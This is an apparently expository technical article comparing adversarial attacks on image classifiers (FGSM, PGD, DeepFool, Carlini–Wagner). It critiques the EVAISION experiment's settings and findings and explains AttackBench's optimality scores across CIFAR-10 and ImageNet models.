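The full attack is slow. An adapted copy of Carlini's code sets nine search steps for c, each with 10,000 iterations. With that many iterations, Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to attack 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They also tested two versions limited to 100 iterations in total, after tuning the learning rate and c separately for each dataset. In their results, the hardest target for each image is the wrong label on which the attack performed worst.

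| Search | Digits, any wrong label | Digits, hardest target | CIFAR-10, hardest target | ImageNet, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 values of c, 10,000 iterations each | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 values of c, 25 iterations each | 100% | 69.9% | 98.7% | 80.6% |
| 1 value of c, 100 iterations | 99.4% | 31.7% | 95.8% | 66.2% |

For the hardest targets, the full search succeeds on every image for both the CIFAR-10 network and the digit network. With only one value of c, the attack succeeds three times as often on the CIFAR-10 network, which would make the digit network look much more robust. The untargeted results on digits hardly change when the search is shortened, so a short run is much less risky when any wrong label counts as success.

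By default, the Carlini–Wagner attack in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, runs 50 iterations with c fixed at 1 and does not search for a better value. When the attack fails on an image, the code returns the clean image, so a poorly chosen c can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged.

The tanh formula causes another problem in short runs. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam changes w by roughly 0.01 per iteration. Moving a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 20 iterations, but moving a nearly black one from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 235, because tanh is almost flat there. In the Torchattacks code, a pixel of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite w, where the slope is zero, so it can never change. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0. Carlini and Wagner avoided infinite values by scaling the formula slightly.

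*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) varied the strength of Carlini–Wagner by changing the number of search steps for c, from 3 to 11 on digits, with only 10 iterations and a learning rate of 0.01. If the optimiser is Adam, as in Torchattacks, 10 iterations can move a mid-grey pixel by only about 0.05, and a dark one by much less, however many values of c are tried. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg and Schkoda, 2025) kept the wide search when attacking LeNet, starting c at 0.001 and allowing values up to 10¹⁰, and used a learning rate of 0.1, ten times that of the first paper.

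### Choosing a target label makes the change larger

Carlini and Wagner measured how much harder it is to reach a particular label. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, and the L2 version of their attack succeeded every time. The figures below are the mean L2 sizes of the changes, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, the easiest-target column gives the untargeted result, and the hardest-target column gives the result for the hardest of 100 randomly chosen labels.

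| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | DeepFool, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

The hardest target class needed a change about twice as large as the easiest on MNIST, three times as large on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. The larger gap on ImageNet is plausible because, with 1,000 classes, the easiest target for an image of a dog may be a closely related breed and the hardest something very different.

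Comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted one can reverse their ranking. On ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner with a random target needed a slightly larger change than untargeted DeepFool (0.96 compared with 0.91), but without a target it needed only 0.32.

FGSM often failed when it had to produce a particular label. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image and counted a failure if none did. When the target was the easiest label to reach, FGSM succeeded on at least 99% of images in all three datasets. For a random target, its success rate fell to 42% on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, and for the hardest target it was at most 1%. The iterative version succeeded on at least 98% of images in every case. Taking many steps thus matters much more when the attacker wants a particular label.

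*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* describes a targeted variant of DeepFool that always steps towards the chosen class's boundary, even when another class's boundary is nearer.

### The original results on small and large networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks. They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of the image and averaged the results. For FGSM, they used the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the images.

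| Network | Images | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 39% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 100% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% |

Far smaller relative changes fooled the large photograph networks than the digit networks, but the photograph networks also had different images, many more input values and more classes, so comparisons within a dataset are more useful. On digits, LeNet needed nearly twice as much change as the fully connected network. In both pairs of photograph networks, the deeper one (Network in Network and GoogLeNet) needed the smaller change. GoogLeNet has far fewer parameters than CaffeNet, so this result does not show that larger models are generally easier to fool.

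FGSM ranks the two ImageNet networks in the opposite order, with GoogLeNet appearing more robust than CaffeNet. The 90% rule may partly explain this. CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of clean images and GoogLeNet 31.3%, so if those mistakes counted, CaffeNet started closer to 90%. FGSM's single step may also have pointed less accurately towards the boundary on GoogLeNet, where it needed about 25 times the change that DeepFool did, compared with 13 times on CaffeNet.

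Carlini and Wagner concluded from their results that earlier attacks did worse on harder tasks, because the models were more complex, while their own did better. The comparison with DeepFool supports this only in part. DeepFool's mean perturbation was 1.6 times the size of Carlini–Wagner's on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet, so its disadvantage did not grow steadily with task difficulty.

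The ImageNet result also did not hold up when Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same network, Inception v3. In their untargeted tests, DeepFool's mean perturbation was 0.38 and Carlini–Wagner's was 0.47. DeepFool's mean excludes the 1.5% of images on which it failed, but its median, which counts each failure as a very large perturbation, was also smaller (0.27 compared with 0.40). Which attack finds the smaller perturbation can therefore depend on the implementation and settings. AttackBench later tested this on a larger scale.

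Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results come closer to a test of model complexity. DeepFool succeeded on 99.7% of images with a seven-layer network and 99.3% with a 28-layer one, neither adversarially trained, but its mean perturbation was 0.18 on the smaller network and 0.51 on the larger. Carlini–Wagner's perturbations averaged 0.15 and 0.13, so the larger network was not harder to fool. DeepFool's perturbations were close in size to Carlini–Wagner's on the seven-layer network but nearly four times as large on the 28-layer one.

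## Five image classifiers under four attacks: the EVAISION experiment

The results of Zarras et al. clearly support DeepFool as the most consistent attack on handwritten digits, but not on the other two datasets. The attacks also ran under very different limits. FGSM could change a pixel by five times as much as PGD, DeepFool had no limit on the size of its changes, and Carlini–Wagner had only ten iterations for each value of c.

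### The tool, the models and the images

EVAISION is software that Zarras et al. wrote to run and evaluate evasion attacks. The user chooses an attack and its settings, and EVAISION prepares the images, generates altered copies and measures how the model's predictions change. The attack code comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library whose defaults apply to any setting EVAISION doesn't specify.

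The models differ greatly in size. VGG11, with ten outputs instead of its usual 1,000, has about 129 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as LeNet. MobileNetV2 is a deep network designed for phones. It has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, and separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own before combining them. The paper has no separate section on the fifth model, Simple CNN (convolutional neural network). However, the MobileNetV2 section opens by describing two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and some fully connected layers. This description doesn't fit MobileNetV2 and is probably meant for Simple CNN.

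Zarras et al. used three ten-class datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 photographs. The inputs differed between models. The fully connected network received CIFAR-10 in greyscale, MobileNetV2 received three copies of each greyscale image in place of colour channels, and VGG11 received every image enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels.

### How much accuracy each model lost

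In the table below, clean accuracy is a percentage and the last four columns are accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 92 | 68 | 33 | 91 | 11 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 91 | 11 | 1 | 93 | 6 |
| MNIST | Simple CNN | 96 | 84 | 86 | 72 | 86 |
| MNIST | MobileNetV2 | 96 | 8 | 3 | 96 | 17 |
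| MNIST | VGG11 | 96 | 4 | 15 | 93 | 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 87 | 54 | 24 | 76 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 82 | 43 | 25 | 72 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Simple CNN | 89 | 64 | 45 | 83 | 78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MobileNetV2 | 84 | 65 | 75 | 54 | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG11 | 87 | 60 | 74 | 78 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 39 | 24 | 32 | 27 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 48 | 29 | 37 | 27 | 18 |
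| CIFAR-10 | Simple CNN | 61 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 18 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 50 | 31 | 38 | 31 | 15 |

Over all 15 combinations of model and dataset, DeepFool's average drop was 63 points, compared with 39 for FGSM, 36 for PGD and 30 for Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10 alone, PGD did more damage than DeepFool, with an average drop of 32 points against 28.

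The clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are low. Well-trained versions of VGG11 and MobileNetV2 can classify more than 90% of the dataset's images correctly, so scores of 50% and 18% suggest that something went wrong in training or preparation. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence of how complex models normally behave.

LeNet's reported accuracy on MNIST was 91% before the attacks, so DeepFool cannot have lowered it by 93 points, as the results state. The 91% figure is probably the mistake. Zarras et al. also report a misclassification rate for each model, and in nearly every other case the accuracy and misclassification rate add up to 99% or 100%. For LeNet on MNIST they add up to only 97%. An initial accuracy of 93% would make the 93-point drop possible and bring the total to 99%.

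The experiment also recorded F1-score, precision, recall and mean confidence, but only mean confidence adds much to the comparison. In all 60 cases, for instance, the misclassification rate rises by exactly as many points as accuracy falls.

### DeepFool is clearly the most even attack only on MNIST

Zarras et al. ranked DeepFool as the most consistent attack and Carlini–Wagner as the least. They described PGD as effective but less reliable, and most damaging to simpler models, and FGSM as similarly effective against simple models but nearly harmless to deeper ones. The range (the largest drop minus the smallest) is easy to calculate from their figures.

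| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80 | 85 | 24 | 84 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 22 | 51 | 29 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 32 | 33 | 40 |

On MNIST, DeepFool degrades the classifiers far more evenly than the other attacks. FGSM has the smallest range on Fashion-MNIST, and PGD and DeepFool nearly tie for the smallest on CIFAR-10. Carlini–Wagner is clearly the least even only on Fashion-MNIST, since its range is a point smaller than PGD's on MNIST and the same as FGSM's on CIFAR-10.

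MobileNetV2 distorts the CIFAR-10 row because it could lose only 18 points. Its small drops set the lower end of the range for every attack. Without it, the ranges are 11 points for PGD, 17 for DeepFool, 19 for FGSM and 33 for Carlini–Wagner.

Dividing each drop by clean accuracy is another way to allow for a weak model. With all five models included, DeepFool is then the most even attack on CIFAR-10, with a range of 16 percentage points, followed by PGD at 21, Carlini–Wagner at 46 and FGSM at 54. On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM is still the most even, at 25 against DeepFool's 29. The order on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the measure and on whether a model that barely works is included.

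Simple CNN has an even larger influence on Carlini–Wagner's score. The attack lowered Simple CNN's accuracy on MNIST by 86 points but no other model's by more than 17. Leaving out Simple CNN reduces Carlini–Wagner's range from 84 to 15 on MNIST and from 40 to 13 on CIFAR-10, making it the most even of the four attacks on CIFAR-10. Because the experiment included only five models, one unusual network can reverse the ranking.

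The five repetitions do not solve this problem. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer wrote that the repetitions made the results more credible, while another called the statistical significance "superficial". None of the four attacks involves a random choice under the toolbox's default settings, so repeating one on the same trained model and images should give the same result, apart from small numerical differences. Five runs can therefore measure variation only if the researchers retrain the models or change the images between runs.

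### The architectural explanations mostly follow the MNIST results

Zarras et al. attribute the differences to each network's structure. They argue that the fully connected network has no "spatial awareness" because it treats a picture as a flat list of numbers, while Simple CNN has some but is too shallow to form firm decision boundaries. They credit LeNet's resistance to FGSM and PGD to its convolutions and to max pooling, which removes some noise by keeping only the largest value in each small region. LeNet's simplicity may also have kept it from overfitting, or learning patterns peculiar to its training images.

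For the larger models, they credit MobileNetV2's separable convolutions and residual connections with more efficient feature extraction. They think VGG11's boundaries are robust because its early layers detect simple features and its later layers combine them into complex ones. DeepFool succeeded against VGG11 by exploiting that same complexity.

Several of these explanations account for a pattern that exists only on MNIST.

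| Finding by Zarras et al. | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 resisted FGSM best | Yes | No, third | No, fourth |
| LeNet resisted PGD best | Yes | No, second | No, third |
| Simple CNN resisted DeepFool best | Yes | No, it lost most | No, it lost most |
| MobileNetV2 lost most to DeepFool | Yes | No, it lost least | No, it lost least |
| VGG11 resisted Carlini–Wagner best | Yes | Yes | No, third |

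MobileNetV2's low starting accuracy affects the CIFAR-10 results but not the Fashion-MNIST results. On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM lowered the two deep models' accuracy by 60 and 65 points, compared with 54 for the fully connected network. PGD also lowered the deep models' accuracy most, by 74 and 75 points, compared with 24 to 45 for the three simpler models. These results contradict the claims that FGSM hardly affects deeper models and that PGD mainly affects simpler ones.

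The explanations also do not easily account for the difference between LeNet and Simple CNN. Both are small convolutional networks that appear to use max pooling, yet PGD lowered accuracy on MNIST by 1 point for LeNet and 86 points for Simple CNN. Shallowness cannot explain both results. To find out which feature mattered, the researchers would have had to change one at a time, for example by adding or removing a pooling layer.

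The paper contradicts itself about Carlini–Wagner. According to its results section, the attack hurts simpler models and leaves complex ones "largely unaffected". According to its conclusion, the attack does more damage to complex models such as MobileNetV2, and less than expected to simple ones such as the fully connected network. Each account fits only some of the models. On Fashion-MNIST, the two largest losses were in a simple model, Simple CNN (78 points), and a complex one, MobileNetV2 (75 points). The fully connected network lost 32 points, LeNet 28 and VGG11 13.

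### FGSM had five times PGD's reach

Zarras et al. acknowledge that fixed parameters may have limited the attacks' effect. According to PeerJ, a reviewer of the first revision complained that the manuscript lacked the attacks' hyperparameters.

| Attack | Setting | Largest possible change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| PGD | ε = 0.1, 40 steps of 0.001 | 0.04 |
| DeepFool | Up to 100 iterations | No limit within the pixel range |
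| Carlini–Wagner | 10 iterations for each value of c | No limit within the pixel range |

PGD's nominal budget of 0.1 was half of FGSM's, but its 40 steps could move a pixel by only 0.04 in total. By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts PGD at the original image rather than a random point, so no pixel could end more than 0.04 from its clean value. PGD therefore stayed well within the 0.1 limit, and projecting back to that limit had no effect.

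This helps to explain why FGSM did more damage than PGD in 6 of the 15 combinations. For the fully connected network on MNIST, FGSM caused a 68-point drop and PGD a 33-point drop. Zarras et al. noticed that this network held up better against PGD, although they describe PGD's changes as more targeted. PGD had a fifth of FGSM's reach, so it could easily do less harm to a model whose decision boundaries lie further from the inputs.

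In another eight combinations, PGD did more damage despite its smaller budget. Its changes also fit within FGSM's budget, so these results show how poor FGSM's single step was. VGG11 on Fashion-MNIST kept 27% accuracy under FGSM but only 13% under PGD. The best possible attack with a budget of 0.2 would therefore have left it with at most 13%. On MNIST, VGG11 lost 4 points to FGSM and 15 to PGD, so it seemed resistant to FGSM partly because FGSM's step was badly aimed.

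The same settings were also much weaker for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, compared with the budgets Mądry and colleagues used. Those budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10. PGD's reach of 0.04 was less than a seventh of the MNIST budget but slightly more than the CIFAR-10 budget. That fits LeNet's results, a drop of 1 point on MNIST and 37 on CIFAR-10.

Simple CNN's 86-point drop on MNIST is much larger than the losses Hummel and colleagues found for a small convolutional network, which lost about 1 point to PGD at ε = 0.02 and about 5 at ε = 0.05. Simple CNN may have been unusually fragile, or its pixels may have been on a different scale from the other models'. The cause matters for the whole ranking because Simple CNN accounts for most of PGD's and Carlini–Wagner's ranges on MNIST.

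If the user supplies no correct labels, the toolbox's FGSM and PGD push each image away from whatever label the model gives it. As with DeepFool, this can accidentally correct a mistake, and MobileNetV2 misclassified 82% of CIFAR-10 before the attack. If FGSM had made the model misclassify the 18% of images it originally got right but corrected another 15%, accuracy would have fallen by only 3 points, the drop that Zarras et al. report. Whether this happened depends on how EVAISION called the attack.

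### DeepFool had no limit

DeepFool could keep enlarging its perturbation until the label changed or it had used 100 iterations. If it had reduced all five models to zero accuracy, the ranges would be 5 points on MNIST, 7 on Fashion-MNIST and 43 on CIFAR-10, because the models' clean accuracies differed by those amounts. A perfect attack would therefore look extremely consistent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but less consistent on CIFAR-10 than any of the four real attacks.

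DeepFool's even results on MNIST are therefore largely what its objective would produce on any set of models with similar clean accuracies. They don't show that perturbations of similar size fooled the models, since a model fooled by faint perturbations would have the same accuracy drop as one fooled only by conspicuous ones. None of the six reported metrics measures perturbation size.

Zarras et al. remark that DeepFool's changes were easier to see than those of the other attacks. This is plausible given the settings, even though DeepFool looks for the smallest change. On a 28 × 28 greyscale image, PGD's perturbation could have an L2 size of at most 0.04 × 28 = 1.12, whereas DeepFool's averaged 2.11 when Carlini and Wagner ran it on their own digit network.

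The confidence figures suggest that DeepFool mostly stopped near the decision boundary. At the boundary two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 50%. After DeepFool, mean confidence on MNIST was between 38% and 48% for all five models. EVAISION used the toolbox's default overshoot of 0.000001 instead of the original 0.02, so a successful adversarial image could end almost exactly on the boundary.

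DeepFool must still have failed on at least a fifth of the MNIST test set when attacking Simple CNN. The model kept 24% accuracy, and because it had misclassified only 4% of the clean images, images that the attack accidentally corrected can account for at most 4 points of that. Zarras et al. attribute the failures to Simple CNN's relatively simple decision boundaries, but simple boundaries ought to help DeepFool, because its linear approximation is exact when the logits are linear.

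The PGD results are stronger evidence against that explanation. PGD reduced the same network to 10% accuracy without changing any pixel by more than 0.04, so small harmful changes existed for many of the images on which DeepFool failed. Similarly, MobileNetV2 on Fashion-MNIST kept 30% accuracy under DeepFool but 9% under PGD. In both cases, DeepFool's search failed to find changes that existed. Its tiny overshoot may have contributed, because rounding could then return some images to the original side of the decision boundary.

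### Carlini–Wagner had a very short search

Any wrong label probably counted as success for Carlini–Wagner, although Zarras et al. describe the attack as targeted. The toolbox's version is untargeted by default, and they list only confidence, learning rate and maximum iterations as its parameters.

The default search tries ten values of c, starting at 0.01 and doubling after each failure, so c never exceeds 5.12. Rony and colleagues found that some MNIST images needed a c of about 32. With ten iterations for each value, the attack had at most 100 iterations per image, compared with 90,000 in the full search described earlier.

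A short search worked in Rony and colleagues' untargeted attacks on digits, but they had tuned its settings for each dataset. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search, which repeatedly halves or doubles the step size to find one that lowers the objective.

This change weakens the attack especially on MNIST, where many pixels are black. With the toolbox's scaling, the slope of the tanh formula is about 0.000001 at a black pixel, compared with 0.5 at mid-grey. Adam compensates for small gradients, but ordinary gradient descent moves a variable in proportion to its gradient, so in ten iterations the attack can hardly change the black background and must rely on the grey edges of the digit. Four of the five models did lose much less accuracy to Carlini–Wagner on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, although digits may also be harder to attack for other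 reasons.

Enlarging the images for VGG11 could create another difference. Going from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into 64. If the attack works on the enlarged image and the model's sensitivity is spread evenly over those 64 pixels, the gradient's length falls by a factor of eight. The smallest c that works on a linear score then rises by a factor of 64. An attack that needed c = 0.4 on small images, as in the two-input example, would need 25.6 on enlarged ones, about five times the largest value in the default search.

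DeepFool would take a step eight times as long in the L2 norm. FGSM and PGD would not be weakened either, since an attacker with the same ε can enlarge any perturbation of the small picture along with the picture. Image size alone could therefore make VGG11 look resistant only to Carlini–Wagner. This explains its drops of 2, 13 and 15 points at least as plausibly as depth, the explanation Zarras et al. give. Running the attack with a larger starting c would help to separate the two.

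Where Carlini–Wagner succeeded, it seems to have ended up close to the boundary, much as DeepFool did. In the three cases with the largest drops (Simple CNN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and MobileNetV2 on Fashion-MNIST), mean confidence afterwards was 34% to 37%. The fully connected network's confidence on MNIST fell by only 5 points. An unfinished search would produce this sharp divide if it had time to reach the boundary on some models but not others. A real difference in the models' robustness could also produce it, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

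### No model withstood all four attacks

Most of the models' apparent resistance disappears under the most damaging attack for each model and dataset. The highest accuracy under these attacks is 16%, for Simple CNN on CIFAR-10, which is not far above guessing. On MNIST, PGD lowered LeNet's accuracy by 1 percentage point and Carlini–Wagner by 6, but DeepFool reduced it to almost zero. On Fashion-MNIST, VGG11's accuracy was 74% under Carlini–Wagner and 9% under DeepFool.

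A PeerJ reviewer found it particularly interesting that simpler models such as LeNet sometimes resisted attacks better than VGG11 and MobileNetV2. Individual results show this, but LeNet's advantage depends on the attack and its settings. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, LeNet lost 49 points less than VGG11 to PGD but 15 points more to Carlini–Wagner.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can look robust under one standard attack and fail completely under another. It is much weaker evidence that DeepFool is the most consistent algorithm, because only DeepFool could change images by any amount and also had enough iterations to make use of that freedom. A fairer test would give FGSM and PGD the same effective budget, run Carlini–Wagner until its results stopped improving, and compare the sizes of the changes that Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool needed.

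## Attacks ranked by the size of the change they need: AttackBench

AttackBench measures how large a change each attack needs, which the experiment by Zarras et al. did not record. DeepFool is the least consistent of the four attacks across AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 models, although it fools them on almost every image. FGSM varies least between models when changes are measured in L2, but it does poorly on all of them.

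### The same query limit for every attack

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks, using code from six public libraries and, where available, the inventors' own. They counted a program separately for each norm, which gave 102 implementations. They ran all 102 against five models on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and 35 of them also against four models on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. This makes 650 runs, although the paper gives a total of 815. They counted any wrong label as a success.

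Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the model's logits, or a backward pass, which computes a gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step can therefore take up to 1,000 steps.

AttackBench counts queries with a wrapper around the model. Once an attack reaches the query limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the run, because some libraries return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was smaller.

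FGSM and PGD need a budget, so AttackBench searches for the smallest one that works on each image. In L∞, the search starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found a budget that fails and a larger one that succeeds, it repeatedly tries the midpoint. The search makes ten tries in all, which gives PGD about 100 steps at each budget.

This search can keep FGSM from overshooting. In the earlier single-pixel example, FGSM failed at ε = 0.3 because it jumped past the region of wrong labels. With AttackBench's search, FGSM would fail at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, then succeed at 32/255. The search would then try 24/255, 20/255, 18/255 and 17/255. The smallest success would be 18/255, or 0.0706, close to the true minimum of 0.0691.

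The query limit constrains Carlini–Wagner much more tightly. The full search described earlier would take 180,000 queries, 90 times the limit of 2,000. Cinà and colleagues used default settings for the other attacks but shortened this one so that its iterations and its search for c together fit within the limit.

### From an accuracy curve to an optimality score

For each image, AttackBench records d, the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack found. If the model already misclassifies the image, d is zero, and if the attack fails, d is infinite. The model's accuracy at a budget of ε is then

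ρ(ε) = the share of images with d > ε.

Plotting this against ε gives a curve that starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner, leaving less area under it.

AttackBench also draws a "best" curve, using the smallest d that any tested attack found for each image. This curve reaches zero at a budget called ε₀, the size of the change needed for the most resistant image. Cinà and colleagues define an attack's local optimality on one model as

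(ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. The term ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, or 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose that two attacks produce the following values of d on five images:

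| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Clean accuracy is 80% and ε₀ is 2, so the area under the curve when no attack succeeds is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The area under each curve is the average of its column, counting any value above 2 as 2. That gives 1.0 for attack A, 0.9 for attack B and 0.8 for the best curve. Local optimality is therefore (1.6 − 1.0) / (1.6 − 0.8) = 75% for A and 87.5% for B.

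Both attacks have a success rate of 100% if the size of the change is not limited. But Attack A's change to image 5 is so large that it scores the same as a failure. An attack that made changes this large to every image would score zero, even if it fooled the classifier every time.

An attack's global optimality is the average of its local scores over several models. It is useful for choosing a generally strong attack, but it can hide large differences between models, so judging consistency requires the local scores.

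Local scores also have a weakness, because the most resistant image sets ε₀. Suppose that image 5 needed a change of 10 instead of 2, and that attack A found one of 20 instead of 4. The ratio of A's change to the best one would stay the same on every image, but A's local optimality would rise from 75% to 96%. Some variation between models may therefore come from how widely their images differ in difficulty.

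### Five models with different defences

The CIFAR-10 models differ mainly in their training and defences, and no pair isolates the effect of depth.

| Model | Training or defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | None (an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, with 28 layers) | 94.8% |
| C2 | Training for a provable guarantee against small changes | 39.0% |
| C3 | Adversarial training with calibrated confidence | 89.9% |
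| C4 | An activation function that disrupts gradients | 65.5% |
| C5 | Adversarial training with extra, augmented data | 92.4% |

The clean accuracies come from a failed run of Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD. The attack stopped after one prediction without computing a gradient, so its success rate was the share of images that each model already misclassified.

The models' clean accuracies differ so much that the accuracy drop would be a poor measure of consistency. Optimality avoids this problem by comparing each attack with the best result on the same model.

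The networks also seem to vary in size, judging by how long PGD took to run on them. The implementation in AdvLib, another attack library, took about 3 seconds on C2, 37 on C3 and more than 260 on C1 and C5. But each model has a different defence or none, so the results cannot show whether complexity affects an attack's performance.

### DeepFool varies most, even though it nearly always succeeds

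These are the L2 optimality scores, as percentages, for the Foolbox versions of the four attacks. The L2 version of FGSM takes its single step along the gradient itself instead of using only the signs of its components.

| Attack | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 66.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 | 37.5 |
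| PGD | 93.6 | 60.6 | 87.3 | 70.6 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 33.0 |
| FGSM | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 38.2 | 20.0 |

DeepFool has by far the largest range, although it was clearly the most even attack by accuracy drop on MNIST in the experiment by Zarras et al. AttackBench's results show the same contrast. DeepFool fooled C1, C3 and C5 on every image, so all three models lost the same share of their clean accuracy, but its optimality on them ranged from 27.1 to 67.2. On C3, it usually made a much larger change than necessary.

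Optimality compares areas under curves, so the scores rank attacks on a model but don't give the ratio between their perturbation sizes. DeepFool's score of 27.1, for example, does not mean that its changes were about four times too large.

DeepFool's average is probably low partly because it stops at the first wrong label instead of trying to shorten the perturbation. It used about 160 queries per image on C1, compared with nearly 2,000 for PGD. The benchmark allows every attack the same maximum number of queries, and DeepFool leaves most of them unused. But it ran about 20 times faster than PGD on that model.

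FGSM has the smallest range of scores, but its average is low and it never scores above 46. Relative to the average score, PGD is the most even attack, with a range equal to 41% of its average, followed by Carlini–Wagner at 48% and FGSM at 52%. DeepFool is the least even by both measures, with a range equal to 163% of its average.

Carlini–Wagner, which Zarras et al. ranked as the least consistent attack, performs about as well as PGD here. The query limit evidently had little effect on its results on C1 and C5, where it scored above 94. The limit may have reduced its scores more on C3 and C4, but measuring by how much would require a longer run.

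Without C4, DeepFool's range falls to 40.1, only slightly more than Carlini–Wagner's 37.5. The order of the four attacks stays the same, but DeepFool is far less even than the rest only when this one model, which has an unusual defence, is included.

### PGD is both strongest and most even in L∞

Foolbox's versions of three of the attacks also have L∞ scores.

| Attack | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average | Range |
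|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 46.8 | 78.6 |
| PGD | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 94.6 | 91.2 | 20.5 |
| FGSM | 56.2 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 32.3 |

PGD now has both the highest average and the smallest range, which falls to 3.1 without C4. Whether FGSM ranked as the most even attack therefore depended on the norm. DeepFool again varies most, with or without C4, and its range without C4 is 52.5.

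FGSM also found smaller changes than DeepFool overall on every model except C1. Although FGSM takes only one step, the budget search gives it several attempts. Its best score, 84.1, was on C2. Training for a provable guarantee may leave a model nearly linear over the relevant distances, and a single full-sized step works well on a linear model.

On C4, DeepFool succeeded on 91.8% of the images but scored only 0.9, so nearly all its successful changes must have been far larger than the best ones. This is probably because a misleadingly small gradient makes DeepFool's step far too long. In the two-input example, cutting the gradient's length from 5 to 0.05 without changing the gap between the logits would lengthen the step from 1 unit to 100.

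Results for FAB (the fast adaptive boundary attack), which also uses a linear estimate of where the decision boundary lies, give some support for this explanation. AdvLib's version scored at least 96.6 on the other four models but only 0.6 on C4, even though it fooled the model on 99.9% of the images. PGD, which sets its step size separately from the gradient's length, did much better. Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the top-ranked attacks make this separation.

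### Two versions of one attack can behave differently

The original DeepFool code and the versions in Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) gave different results on the same models. The benchmark has no separate original version of Carlini–Wagner, so the table includes versions from other libraries. The figures are for L2.

| Attack and source | C1 success | C1 optimality | C5 success | C5 optimality |
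|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, original | 96.3% | 67.2 | 94.9% | 50.0 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 100% | 67.2 | 100% | 50.0 |
| DeepFool, ART | 78.1% | 47.9 | 94.5% | 48.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Foolbox | 100% | 95.8 | 100% | 94.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 100% | 95.5 | 99.2% | 95.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 99.5% | 84.8 | 61.2% | 68.8 |
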